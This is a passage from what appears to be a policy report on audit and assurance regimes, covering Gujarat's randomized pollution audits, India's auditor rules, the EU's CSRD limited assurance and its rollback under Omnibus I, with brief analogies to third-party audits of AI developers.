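Defenders can also argue that Gujarat's audits failed because auditors were poorly supervised. The United States took roughly this view in 2002, when Congress created the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of public companies, with power to investigate and fine them, but let companies keep paying their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

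This argument has force because the experiment did not test client payment under close supervision. In Gujarat's old system, clients paid the auditors and the regulator barely read the reports. But the experiment does show that certification, tenure limits and the threat of being struck off are not enough to ensure accurate audits when nobody repeats the measurements.

### From the experiment to national rules

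The board approved changes to its audits in 2012, and its revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the research. Plants still pay for their audits, but the amount is fixed, and software picks the auditor at random so that neither the plant nor an official can choose. ATIRA, an audit body in the state, also says that the board assigns its clients and sets its charges. J-PAL does not mention routine back-checks or accuracy bonuses in its description of the statewide scheme.

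Later evidence is discouraging. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and published its findings in 2022 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a review of air pollution control in Gujarat. Auditors had assessed the plant's total air emissions in only six of the reports, and had miscalculated them in five of those. Their air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The board had not raised the missing data with the auditors. It was also short of staff. The state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, although the number of permits the board had granted had more than tripled since 2008.

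The state government replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not total emissions. Twenty-six reports, mostly from large plants in other industries, cannot show whether auditors stayed honest after the experiment. The new rules also covered the whole state, so no plants remained under the old system for comparison. But random assignment evidently did not make the board follow up on gaps in the reports.

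In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and let the government set guidelines for their fees. Another clause does not fully fit with random assignment, because it lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company) among an auditor's duties. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. As of late May 2026, the National Productivity Council, which runs the system, had not opened applications for auditors.

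### Second readings of sustainability reports and AI tests

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same thing. A second practitioner can check some sustainability information in a similar way, by going back to the fuel invoices or visiting the site again. For emissions at suppliers, they can usually only repeat the calculation, which leaves the estimate as rough as before. If a company sets a target for 2040, nobody can check the result until then.

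Paying for accuracy is even harder to transfer. If a company has to decide which issues matter enough to report, two competent practitioners may honestly disagree about its choice. A bonus for agreeing with the back-checker would then reward the practitioner for guessing the back-checker's opinion.

AI safety tests are in one respect easier to repeat than pollution readings. A factory's waste changes from day to day, so the engineers could expose false reporting only by averaging many readings. An evaluator can rerun a test as often as necessary with the same model version, questions and settings, provided the developer preserves that version and grants access to it. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates and could run their filters harder on the day. A developer could similarly give the evaluator a version with stronger safeguards than the one its customers use. A back-check should therefore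 test the deployed version, though no number of reruns can settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The bunching below the limit was visible because hundreds of plants had to meet the same standards. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their tests and thresholds differ, so a similar pattern would be very hard to see. But a regulator with so few reports could back-check all of them instead of 20%.

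Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. Sustainability reporting laws typically require companies to disclose their emissions but don't limit them, so a company that honestly reports high emissions breaks no rule. Better assurance would give readers better information, but any change in the company's conduct would have to come from investors, customers or another law. An unfavourable audit would give an AI developer a similar reason to respond only if it had consequences, such as a regulator's order or the developer's own commitment to hold back the model.

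Some writers on AI audits want to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator choose auditors or a central fund pay them, partly because technology companies can bind the auditors they hire with nondisclosure agreements. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out that public appointment adds bureaucracy and delay, and that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public body would. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for more than a year, because auditors need time to learn how such clients work. This would suit AI developers better than an annual lottery.

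*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an auditor's payment never depend on the audit's result, and that staff wait for a set period before moving between an auditor and a developer. Where developers pay auditors directly, it suggests that publishing the terms of the audit may improve quality. These rules would reduce the pressure on an auditor, but a regulator would still need someone to rerun a sample of the tests to find out whether the auditor had given in.

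## The EU mandate for limited assurance and the first assured reports

In 2022 the EU made assurance compulsory for the sustainability reports of many large companies, but it left those companies to appoint and pay their own practitioners. The first reports under the new rules, for 2024, cover a much wider range of subjects than an emissions report does, from wages to biodiversity. Practitioners gave nearly all of them clean conclusions.

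### From an optional check to a required conclusion

The EU's earlier rules, the Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014, applied mainly to listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. The auditor had to check only that the company had published a non-financial statement, not whether its figures were correct. Member states could choose whether to require verification of the content.

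Many companies bought assurance anyway, on terms they largely set themselves. In *The CSRD*, Kamp-Roelands examined the 75 companies in the three main Dutch share indices and found that 45 had some assurance for 2023. In 15 cases it covered only selected indicators, and Shell's covered only carbon dioxide. For 16 companies, the practitioner used only the company's own reporting criteria.

The CSRD, which the EU adopted in 2022, removed most of this freedom. A company within its scope must obtain at least limited assurance on all the sustainability information the law requires, with the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) as the criteria. Omnibus I has since reduced the number of companies it covers.

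For 2024, 63 of the 75 Dutch companies had assurance, even though the Netherlands had not yet written the CSRD into national law. For 57 of the 63, the assurance covered all the required information. Two companies, Azerion and Flow Traders, published sustainability information without assurance and gave the missing law as their reason.

### Why the EU started at the limited level

The legislators said they wanted sustainability reports to have a similar level of assurance to financial statements. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give several reasons for starting with limited assurance. There was no agreed standard for sustainability assurance, so practitioners might disagree about what reasonable assurance required, especially for qualitative statements and statements about the future. Practitioners and companies also needed time to develop, and reasonable assurance costs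 more.

The EU had no standard for either limited or reasonable assurance when practitioners signed the first reports. This was a problem for limited assurance too, because it leaves practitioners more freedom over how much to check.

The arguments from cost and experience are stronger. A company that has never collected data on its suppliers' workers may need several years to build controls that a practitioner could test. The directive lets companies buy reasonable assurance in the meantime. It also included a plan for a general move to reasonable assurance, but Omnibus I removed it.

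### What the conclusion covers

The practitioner's conclusion must deal with four matters:

- Whether the report complies with the ESRS.
- The process by which the company decided what to report.
- Digital tagging, which means attaching machine-readable labels so that software can find, say, every company's scope 1 emissions. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026), from the federation of European accounting bodies, notes that companies need not tag their reports until the Commission adopts detailed rules.
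- Disclosures under the EU Taxonomy, a classification of environmentally sustainable activities. Companies report what share of their turnover, capital spending and operating spending qualifies.

The Taxonomy figures are the closest to ordinary accounting. If a company with a turnover of €500 million reports that 12% of it qualifies, the practitioner can trace €60 million to the accounts and check that no subsidiary is missing. It is harder to check whether each activity meets the technical conditions, such as doing no significant harm to other environmental goals.

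### Assurance without an EU standard

The CSRD gave the Commission until October 2026 to adopt a standard for limited assurance, but companies began publishing their 2024 reports in early 2025. Member states could apply national standards in the meantime. To limit differences between countries, the committee of EU audit regulators, CEAOB (2024), issued guidelines three months before the first reporting year ended. The guidelines are not binding and do not override national rules.

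Practitioners therefore worked from several texts. French practitioners had guidelines from the national audit regulator, H2A's *Lignes directrices Certification durabilité* (2024). The Dutch accountants' body had its own standard, based on ISAE 3000. In a sample of 52 large EU companies, Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025) found that two-thirds of the assurance reports followed ISAE 3000 itself and the rest followed a national standard. ISSA 5000 came out only in November 2024. A year later, France, Germany and the Netherlands were still considering whether to adopt it, according to IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

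A practitioner would normally study the company and its controls, assess where the report is most likely to be wrong, and plan the checks accordingly. Because time was short, the CEAOB guidelines let practitioners skip that assessment in the first year and pick out the disclosures where material misstatements were likely to arise. Practitioners also did not have to test individual records or controls, in the first year or later, although they could if they thought it effective. One practitioner could therefore follow the guidelines by tracing a sample of accident figures to hospital and payroll records, and another by asking the safety manager how the company compiled the figures and comparing the total with the previous year's.

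The CEAOB also warns that practitioners often cannot add misstatements together. A verifier at a power station can add up errors in tonnes, but a sustainability report might omit a policy on child labour and understate water use by 3%, which have no common unit. The practitioner has to judge whether these misstatements, taken together, could affect readers' decisions.

The European Union acknowledged in Omnibus I that companies had raised concerns about practitioners' work and that the lack of harmonised standards was contributing to the problem. It nevertheless extended the Commission's deadline for adopting a standard to 1 July 2027.

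### Double materiality, step by step

Under the ESRS, companies report on the sustainability matters that are material to them, so a company's most consequential decision may be to leave a subject out. The test is called double materiality because a matter can qualify through either the company's effects on people and the environment or the matter's effects on the company's finances.

The standards do not prescribe a single method, but a typical assessment goes as follows:

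1. The company maps its operations, suppliers and customers.
2. It lists the impacts, risks and opportunities that might matter, using sources such as scientific research, incident records and consultation with people who could be affected.
3. It rates each impact by its severity and, if the impact has not yet happened, by its likelihood. Severity depends on how grave and how widespread the harm is and how hard it would be to put right.
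4. It rates each financial risk or opportunity by its likely size and its probability.
5. It sets thresholds and reports on everything that passes either test.

Suppose a furniture maker scores severity, financial size and likelihood from 1 to 5 each, multiplies the three scores, and treats any result of 12 or more as material.

| Matter | Impact score | Financial score | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
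| Forest loss at timber suppliers | 5 × 3 = 15 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Yes, for its impact |
| Storm damage to a coastal factory | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Yes, for its financial effect |
| Wood dust that workers breathe in | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Yes, for both |
| Solvent spills into a river | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 | No |

A report meant only to inform investors about financial risks would not include the forest loss. The company left the solvent spills out of its report, so the practitioner has to decide whether it was entitled to do so.

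The practitioner might first ask an ecologist, who would have rated the severity of a spill 5 instead of 4. That would raise the score to 10, which is still below the threshold for reporting. The practitioner then compares the likelihood score with the company's records. The company scored likelihood at 2, which on its scale means about once in ten years, but its incident log lists three spills in the past two years. A 4 means about once a year, so the likelihood should be at least 4 and the score at least 16. The company should therefore have reported on the spills.

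The practitioner reached this result by applying the company's own scale to its records, without replacing management's judgment about how bad a spill is or where to set the threshold. In the same way, they can check whether the list of sites includes a factory the company bought last year, or whether managers dropped a matter that several people they consulted had raised.

The practitioner should also check the threshold. If the furniture maker's threshold had been 8 last year, it would have had to report on the spills then, and the practitioner should ask why it raised the figure. Changes to assessments are common. *State of Play 2026* (2026), by EFRAG, the body that drafts the ESRS, found that 82% of companies had updated their assessments for their reports on 2025. The changes ranged from small corrections to new scores and thresholds and, in some cases, a completely new assessment after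 a merger.

When the disputed score decides the outcome and no record can settle it, the practitioner can ask what research the company relied on and whether it considered contrary evidence. If informed people could reasonably choose either score, management's choice stands. This leaves room for self-interest, because a company can make several defensible choices that all keep awkward subjects out of the report. As with emission factors, the practitioner has to look at the choices together.

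The CEAOB expects practitioners to check that the company's published description of how it identified material matters matches what it did, and that the process meets the ESRS. If they believe the process missed any material matters, their conclusion must reflect this. But Kamp-Roelands found that some Dutch conclusions stated only that the process matched the company's own description of it. A company that consulted only its investors could receive such a conclusion if it disclosed this.

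The practitioner separately judges which errors are material. Wood dust is a material subject for the furniture maker, but understating average exposure by 1% would probably not affect anyone's decisions. If the error hid that one factory exceeded the legal limit, it probably would.

AI developers make similar choices when they decide which dangers to discuss in a risk report. If a developer's incident log contains a kind of failure that the report omits, a practitioner can object without making their own ranking of the dangers.

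### Who may give the assurance

The firm that audits a company's accounts, its statutory auditor, also provides the sustainability assurance by default. Member states may open the work to other audit firms and to accredited independent providers, such as engineering or certification companies. A state that admits independent providers must also admit other audit firms.

A statutory auditor who also assures the sustainability report is well placed to notice when it contradicts the accounts, for example if the accounts assume that a gas-fired furnace will close in 2030 and the report has it running until 2040. But the legislators worried that using statutory auditors would make the largest audit firms more dominant, which could raise fees and weaken independence.

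Independent providers must meet requirements equivalent to those for auditors on training, ethics, quality control and sanctions. Statutory auditors need at least eight months of practical training to qualify, though the directive exempted those who were already approved.

The Dutch government initially proposed reserving sustainability assurance for auditors, arguing that they already had quality and ethics systems that others could not realistically match in a short time. It later began to explore admitting independent providers. France lets companies appoint their statutory auditor, a different auditor or an independent body (H2A, *Mission de certification des informations en matière de durabilité*, 2025). By the end of 2025, it had authorised 3,961 auditors and 19 independent bodies (H2A, *Rapport annuel 2025*).

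The French market for large listed companies is nevertheless concentrated. AMF's *CSRD* (2025), a study by the country's financial markets regulator, covered 91 companies that had published sustainability statements. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) provided 84% of the assurance, and adding Mazars and Grant Thornton brings the share to 96%. In the Dutch sample, the Big Four had 58 of the 63 engagements. Two of the largest Dutch companies used the certification firms Lloyd's Register and DNV for 2023, but every provider for 2024 was an audit firm.

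Legal permission alone therefore did little to bring new providers to the largest French companies in the first year. An independent body has to get accredited and then compete with a firm that already knows the client's accounts. The CSRD gave the Commission until the end of 2028 to review how concentrated the market had become.

To protect independence, the directive bars fees that depend on the result and bars the firm that gives the assurance from helping to prepare the report. It also lets shareholders who hold more than 5% of a company propose that an accredited provider from a different firm and network report on selected parts of the sustainability information. Of these measures, this would come closest to the back-checks in Gujarat, but it happens only if shareholders ask for it.

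Public regulators also inspect practitioners' work. H2A first inspected sustainability assurance in 2025, at ten firms. Inspectors can learn much more about the quality of the checks from the working papers than readers can from the published conclusion.

### Conclusions in the first round

Three studies counted the conclusions on reports for 2024. Their samples may overlap, so the numbers should not be added together.

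| Study | Assured companies | Qualified conclusions | Emphasis paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF: French listed companies | 91 | 3 | 20% on the materiality process, 89% on ESRS compliance |
| Accountancy Europe: large EU companies | 52 | 0 | 50%, including paragraphs on other matters |
| Kamp-Roelands: Dutch listed companies | 63 | 0 | 94% |

PwC's *Insights from the first 100 CSRD reports* also reports very few qualified conclusions, although PwC sells this kind of assurance and has an interest in how the public sees it.

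So few qualifications are surprising for a first attempt. About a third of the Dutch companies that came under the CSRD for 2024 had obtained no assurance the year before. The Belgian auditors' institute, IBR-IRE, reported that all the first-year reports it examined relied on estimates and on exemptions that let companies phase in some disclosures.

There are innocent explanations for the small number of qualified conclusions. Before publishing, companies usually correct the errors a practitioner finds, so even very effective assurance can produce few qualified conclusions. The exemptions also removed some of the hardest disclosures from the first reports, and rough estimates can still meet the criteria.

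The other possibility is that practitioners did not look hard enough or were reluctant to object, and the published conclusions cannot rule this out. In Gujarat, the auditors' false readings were discovered only because engineers took the measurements again. Nobody has published comparable repeat checks of CSRD reports.

The qualified conclusions that Accountancy Europe found outside its sample give some idea of what practitioners would not accept. They concerned:

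- inaccurate, inconsistent or incomplete scope 3 emissions;
- missing figures on a company's use of materials;
- reliance on data from third parties that nobody had verified;
- incomplete Taxonomy disclosures.

Practitioners also cited unverified third-party data as a reason for emphasis paragraphs, which leave the conclusion unqualified. The difference may be justified, since one company might use outside data for a minor figure and another for its largest source of emissions, or one might disclose the weakness and another might not. But practitioners had no common rule for how much unverified data is too much for an unqualified conclusion.

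### Emphasis paragraphs and standard wording

In the Dutch sample, 59 of the 63 assurance reports had an emphasis paragraph. Of these, 41 mentioned both the subjectivity of the materiality assessment and inherent limits on the reliability of the data, seven mentioned only the subjectivity of the assessment, and six mentioned only the limits of the data. Most used highly standardised wording. Only five raised something more specific, such as how the company treated the emissions from a particular transaction.

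The year before, practitioners had included such a paragraph in only two of 45 reports and had qualified two conclusions. One of the qualified conclusions was for DSM-Firmenich, which had just merged. KPMG could not confirm that the company's scope 3 figure was complete, because the spending data behind it could not be fully reconciled with the accounts.

Kamp-Roelands suggests that in 2024 auditors may have asked clients to describe the uncertainties in their reports so that the auditors could refer to them. This can be good practice, since readers learn about a weakness the company might have left out. It becomes a problem if the uncertainty is so large that the auditor lacks the evidence for a clean conclusion. There were only two qualifications in one year and none in the next, which is too little data to show that this happened.

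Wording that appears in nearly every report does not help readers tell weak reports from strong ones. French practitioners were somewhat more specific. The AMF classed most of their emphasis paragraphs on the materiality process as generic, but about half of those on ESRS compliance addressed particular topics or disclosures.

Air France-KLM's assurance report was the only one in the Dutch sample to describe the matters that required most of the practitioner's attention. Eight reports did so in 2023, usually about scope 3 emissions. Eumedion, which represents institutional investors in the Netherlands, wants these sections back. Readers would learn more from them than from a general warning about uncertainty, because they would see where the practitioner had difficulty and how the practitioner dealt with it.

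### Responsibility for the conclusion

The CEAOB suggested that practitioners conclude on whether the information was "fairly presented" in accordance with the ESRS. None of the Dutch reports used this wording. Most concluded instead on whether the company had prepared the information in accordance with the criteria.

To conclude on fair presentation, a practitioner has to consider the overall impression a report gives as well as the individual requirements. For example, a company might disclose every figure the ESRS require but put its worst one in a footnote on page 300. Kamp-Roelands thinks practitioners may have avoided the term "fair presentation" because they feared lawsuits.

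Practitioners were also careful about whom they addressed. Of the 63 Dutch assurance reports, 34 were addressed to both the shareholders and the board, and none explicitly to the wider group who might use a sustainability report. KPMG's report on Unilever states that anyone other than Unilever who relies on it does so at their own risk.

This limit on responsibility is hard to reconcile with double materiality. The furniture maker must report on solvent spills because they harm people and wildlife downstream, but if the practitioner checked the report carelessly, the people downstream may have no claim against the practitioner's firm. A practitioner who attests an AI risk report could limit their responsibility in the same way, although most of the people at risk would be outside the AI company.

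### Fees

The AMF found that sustainability assurance fees averaged 8% of total audit fees, ranging from 1% to 25%. Accountancy Europe estimated an average of 19% of the statutory audit fee, ranging from 2% to 76%. The two studies used different samples and different bases, so the lower French average doesn't mean that French practitioners did less work.

The range within each study is more informative. If two companies each pay €5 million for their statutory audit, and one pays 2% of that for sustainability assurance while the other pays 76%, their assurance fees are €100,000 and €3.8 million. Some of the difference must come from the companies themselves, since a bank with a single office in each country is easier to check than a miner. But both companies could receive the same unmodified limited assurance conclusion. A reader would learn more about how much work was done from the fee and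 the hours than from the conclusion, though a high fee doesn't prove that the work was good.

### The second round

EFRAG identified 905 assured statements for 2025, up from 656 for 2024. Only 554 companies appear in both groups. Some companies in countries that had not transposed the CSRD into national law stopped publishing assured statements, while companies from countries that had recently transposed it joined the group. Voluntary assurance can evidently lapse when companies expect the obligation to be delayed or removed.

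Companies chose largely the same topics as the year before, and the average number they treated as material was unchanged at 6.4 of the ten ESRS topics. Climate change and the company's own workforce were each material for 99% of companies, and biodiversity for 41%. EFRAG analysed the statements with a generative AI system and checked the results by hand. The analysis covered what companies disclosed, so it does not show whether assurance practitioners had become stricter.

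Limited assurance remained the norm. EY (2026), which sells assurance, examined 196 statements for 2025 and found that 88.8% had limited assurance over the whole statement, the same share as for 2024.

In the Netherlands the mandate coincided with a fall in the level of assurance. For 2023, three of the 75 companies had reasonable assurance and another five combined reasonable and limited assurance. For 2024, none had reasonable assurance alone and four combined the two. Companies that had previously bought reasonable assurance may have seen no reason to keep exceeding the legal minimum. Reasonable assurance is also much harder to give on a full ESRS statement than on a few chosen indicators, so the companies may have accepted a lower level of assurance over more information.

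### Whether readers notice the level

The case for offering two levels of assurance depends partly on readers giving more weight to the higher one. Kamp-Roelands cites several studies in which assurance improved investors' evaluations, including an experiment with professional investors by Reimsbach, Hahn and Gürtürk. But an improvement over no assurance does not show that readers distinguish limited from reasonable assurance.

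To find out, an experimenter could randomly assign readers to three groups and give them the same sustainability report with no assurance, a limited assurance conclusion or a reasonable assurance conclusion. If the groups rated the report's credibility at 5, 7 and 7 out of 10, assurance would have raised its credibility, but the level would have made no difference. Readers would be trusting the limited conclusion as much as one that rests on much more work. If the ratings were 5, 6 and 8, readers would be responding to the level, though they might still misjudge how much checking each involves.

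Kamp-Roelands notes that relatively little research has examined how practitioners word their conclusions. A 2025 study by Braam and colleagues looked at the reports themselves and found that reasonable assurance was associated with a smaller gap between what companies reported and how they performed. Readers would benefit from this difference only if they knew which level of assurance a report had received.

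## The planned step-up to reasonable assurance and its removal

When the EU adopted the CSRD in 2022, its legislators presented limited assurance as a first stage towards reasonable assurance. They dropped the planned move in 2026, before anyone had found out whether companies and practitioners could manage it.

### The original plan

The CSRD required the Commission to adopt standards for limited assurance by 1 October 2026. The Commission was also to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by 1 October 2028, but only after assessing whether reasonable assurance was feasible for auditors and companies. DRSC (2024), Germany's accounting standards body, described the second task as assessing whether to develop such a standard at all.

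The directive set no date for companies to switch to reasonable assurance. The Commission would have set that date in a delegated act, a detailed rule that it adopts under powers given by a directive and that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. Four things had to happen: the Commission had to carry out the assessment, find reasonable assurance feasible and adopt the act, and Parliament and the Council had to let it stand. As an illustration, if each had an independent 80% chance, the step-up would have had a 41% chance of happening (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A plan with this many conditions can easily fail even if nobody tries to stop it.

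### The rollback

On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed two directives, arguing that reporting rules were harming European competitiveness. The first, known as "stop-the-clock", changed only deadlines. It became law in April 2025 and delayed reporting by two years for large companies that had not yet started, so their first reports would cover 2027 instead of 2025.

The second proposal, Omnibus I, changed the substance of the law. It removed the step-up and the deadline for the limited assurance standard. The Commission would indefinitely keep its power to adopt that standard, and it planned to issue targeted guidelines by 2026, according to Accountancy Europe's *Letter to CEAOB on sustainability assurance guidelines and standards* (2025). The Council kept these parts of the proposal in its June 2025 position, as the *CSRD CSDDD Omnibus table* shows. Parliament adopted its own position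 in November, and the two reached agreement on 9 December.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), restored a deadline for limited assurance but not the step-up to reasonable assurance. It entered into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the reporting changes into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

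| | Original CSRD | February 2025 proposal | Final directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies covered | At least two of: over 250 employees, over €50 million turnover, over €25 million in assets | Over 1,000 employees, plus over €50 million turnover or €25 million in assets | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover |
| Limited assurance standard | By 1 October 2026 | No deadline | By 1 July 2027 |
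| Reasonable assurance standard | By 1 October 2028, if feasible | Removed | Removed |

Grant Thornton's *Omnibus proposal European Commission 26 February 2025* estimated that the proposal would cut the number of companies covered from over 49,000 to under 10,000, or by about 80%. The final directive covers even fewer, because it kept the proposed employee threshold but raised the turnover threshold to nine times the proposed figure. Some companies that have already published assured reports will no longer be covered from the 2027 financial year, and member states may exempt them for 2025 and 2026 as well.

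The EU also cut the number of datapoints, or individual figures and descriptions, that the remaining companies have to report. The revised ESRS that the Commission put to consultation in May 2026 had over 60% fewer mandatory datapoints and over 70% fewer in total, according to Eye on ESG's *European Commission publishes revised ESRS for consultation* (2026). The Commission adopted revised standards by early July, as EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026) reported.

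Restoring the step-up would be harder than carrying out the original plan, because the Commission would now have to propose a new directive, whereas it could have introduced reasonable assurance by delegated act. The next scheduled review of the law, due by April 2031, must consider whether to bring more companies back into scope. Accountancy Europe expects assurance to stay at the limited level for the foreseeable future.

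### New limits on evidence

Omnibus I also made reasonable assurance harder by limiting the evidence available. Companies with up to 1,000 employees may now refuse a customer's request for sustainability data beyond what a short voluntary standard covers. The customer may use estimates instead, and the practitioner must respect the smaller company's right to refuse.

Suppose a furniture maker wants to know how much forest each of its timber suppliers has cleared, and the voluntary standard does not include that figure. A sawmill with 300 workers can decline to answer, and the furniture maker can estimate the clearance from the volume of timber it bought. The practitioner can check the calculation but cannot insist on seeing the sawmill's own records. Checking the calculation may be enough for limited assurance, but for reasonable assurance the practitioner would want evidence from outside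 the company, such as satellite images.

Companies may also leave out trade secrets, classified information and, in exceptional cases, facts whose disclosure would seriously damage their commercial position. They must disclose that they have used the exemption and reconsider it each year. Omissions made to avoid commercial damage also must not prevent a fair and balanced understanding of the company's main risks and impacts. The legislators made all these omissions subject to assurance, so a practitioner can ask to see the withheld information and judge whether the company was entitled to withhold it. A similar rule would suit AI risk reports, since developers have good reasons to keep some details of dangerous capabilities private and could misuse those reasons to hide bad results.

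### The draft standard of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, running until 18 January 2027, on a draft limited assurance standard. The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) reports that the draft draws on technical advice from the CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators, which proposed adjusting an international standard.

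That standard is ISSA 5000. In March 2024 the European Commission (2024) had asked the CEAOB for EU-specific "add-ons (and possible carve-outs)" to it. An add-on is an extra requirement, for example on how to check that a company has applied double materiality correctly. A carve-out removes or disapplies part of the international text. ISSA 5000 works with any suitable reporting criteria, so it has no detailed rules on matters specific to EU law, such as a supplier's right to refuse data.

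Under Omnibus I, the EU standard must set out practitioners' procedures, including how they plan the engagement, how they consider and respond to risks, and what types of conclusion they can give. It must also be developed under public oversight and contribute to credible reports. Companies, practitioners, investors and campaign groups are being consulted on the CEAOB's proposed adjustments and on how the standard could work best in the EU.

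The CEAOB was originally due to advise on ISSA 5000 by May 2025, but before this draft the Commission asked it to concentrate on guidelines instead. Accountancy Europe (2025) objected, arguing that firms working in several countries would face a lighter burden if EU rules matched the international standard. Its members would benefit directly from matching rules, but so would multinationals that would otherwise have to pay for two sets of procedures.

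Carve-outs affect the strength of the assurance more than add-ons do. A practitioner can comply with both sets of rules by carrying out any procedure the EU adds, but if the EU removes one, an engagement that meets the EU standard may fall short of ISSA 5000, and a reader abroad may not realise it.

If the Commission meets its July 2027 deadline, the standard will arrive before the next wave of companies publishes its first reports in 2028. By then, practitioners will have signed conclusions on three years of reports without it.

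### The cost of reasonable assurance

The directive's one stated reason for dropping the step-up is to avoid increasing the cost of assurance. The Commission said that staying with limited assurance "keeps the requirement on companies proportionate", as quoted in Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026).

The best-known cost figures predate the first reports. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancy Milieu studied the first draft of the ESRS for EFRAG in their *Cost-benefit analysis of the First Set of draft European Sustainability Reporting Standards*. *The Price of Transparency*, a summary by the software vendor Tangelo, gives the annual totals for all companies as €2.6 to €3.9 billion for limited assurance and €6 to €9.7 billion for reasonable assurance. Both exceed the estimated recurring cost of preparing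 the reports, which was €1.9 billion.

Reasonable assurance would therefore have cost about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as limited assurance, adding €3.4 to €5.8 billion a year. Across 49,000 companies, the average annual bill would have risen from €53,000–€80,000 to €122,000–€198,000.

A large company would pay more than the average. Tangelo estimates that limited assurance costs a listed company that already reported under the EU's older rules at least €360,000 a year. Multiplying by the same ratios gives about €830,000 to €900,000 for reasonable assurance, or about half a million euros more. That increase is about 0.1% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €450 million.

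Half a million euros is still large compared with the cost of reporting. Prometeia's *CBA of Amended ESRS* (2025), based on an early draft of the revised standards, estimated recurring reporting costs of €111,000 to €115,000 a year for companies with fewer than 10,000 employees. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different companies and standards, but managers could reasonably object to paying more for assurance than for reporting.

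According to BDO's *The European Commission's first Omnibus arrives*, the Commission expected its changes to the CSRD and ESRS to save companies €4.4 billion a year. That estimate covers the whole package of reporting changes, most visibly the release of thousands of companies from the law. It does not measure the saving from dropping reasonable assurance, which no company had yet been required to buy.

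### Capacity and the quality of the criteria

Two other arguments for removal concern whether practitioners could have done the work. The first is that there were too few of them. This was a serious worry while the law covered 49,000 companies, but Omnibus I eased it by reducing the number covered. If a reasonable assurance engagement takes 2.5 times as much work as a limited one, 10,000 of them need about as much work as 25,000 limited engagements, roughly half the number the original law would have required. The remaining companies are larger than average, so the true reduction in work is smaller, but the shortage is clearly less severe than it was.

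The directive also made it easier for audit firms to enter the market. A firm that wants to assure sustainability reports now needs at least one approved partner who meets the requirements, and no longer has to meet the ownership and management rules that apply to firms auditing accounts.

Legislators justified the narrower scope partly by saying that the largest companies are "the most able to absorb the costs associated with ESG reporting". Once the law applied only to these companies, cost also became a weaker reason to rule out reasonable assurance permanently.

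The second argument, that the criteria were immature, is stronger. The Commission was rewriting the ESRS after a single round of reports, and Omnibus I acknowledged that some provisions were unclear. Omnibus I also aimed to reduce the risk that practitioners push companies into reporting unnecessary information. Practitioners take a considerable risk when they have to state positively that a company applied an unclear rule correctly.

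But unsuitable criteria rule out limited assurance as well as reasonable assurance. The revision of the standards should also make reports easier to check, because it favours figures over narrative and Omnibus I requires the standards to call for verifiable information. A legislator worried only about immature criteria could have postponed the 2028 deadline instead of removing the step-up.

### Objections from investors, auditors and campaigners

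Few critics of Omnibus I focused on the level of assurance. In February 2025, investor groups including Eurosif, the PRI and the IIGCC urged the Commission to preserve the substance of the EU's sustainability rules, but their main concern was losing comparable data from companies that would no longer have to report. An investor would reasonably care more about getting a report with limited assurance than about raising the level of assurance for a company that would report anyway.

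In the June 2025 letter, Accountancy Europe, whose members would have earned fees from the step-up, mainly argued for keeping EU rules close to ISSA 5000. The evidence that reasonable assurance improves reports is thin. Braam and colleagues found an association between the two, but companies with accurate reports may be more willing to buy the higher level of assurance.

Campaigners had more success with their complaint about how the Commission prepared the proposal. The Commission had published no impact assessment, the study of options and effects that normally accompanies major EU legislation, and said that the state of the economy made the matter urgent. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better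 Regulation’ rules* (2025) covered Omnibus I and two unrelated proposals. Among other failings, the Commission had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on Omnibus I, although its fast-track procedure allows 48 hours.

The Commission replied that its rules on preparing legislation are not legally binding and allow exceptions in urgent cases. It pointed to a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, and said companies needed certainty before new obligations took effect. Alongside the proposals, it had published a staff document with evidence and cost estimates.

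The inquiry has little direct bearing on assurance. The complaint concerned Omnibus I's changes to a separate law on companies' duty to prevent harm in their supply chains, and the Ombudsman did not rule on whether any of the changes were good policy. But one of the campaigners' arguments also applies to the step-up. They asked how the Commission could rely on an earlier impact assessment, which had supported broad obligations, if circumstances had changed so much that it now wanted to cut those obligations. Similarly, the CSRD had called for a feasibility assessment before the EU decided on reasonable assurance, but the recital removing the step-up mentions only cost.

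The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the case three months after Omnibus I entered into force. It welcomed the Commission's promises to record and explain such exceptions in future, but found that the Commission had not been clear enough about the steps it would take.

### California, the SEC and Australia

Three other jurisdictions also planned to start with limited assurance and move to reasonable assurance later. All three put dates on the second step.

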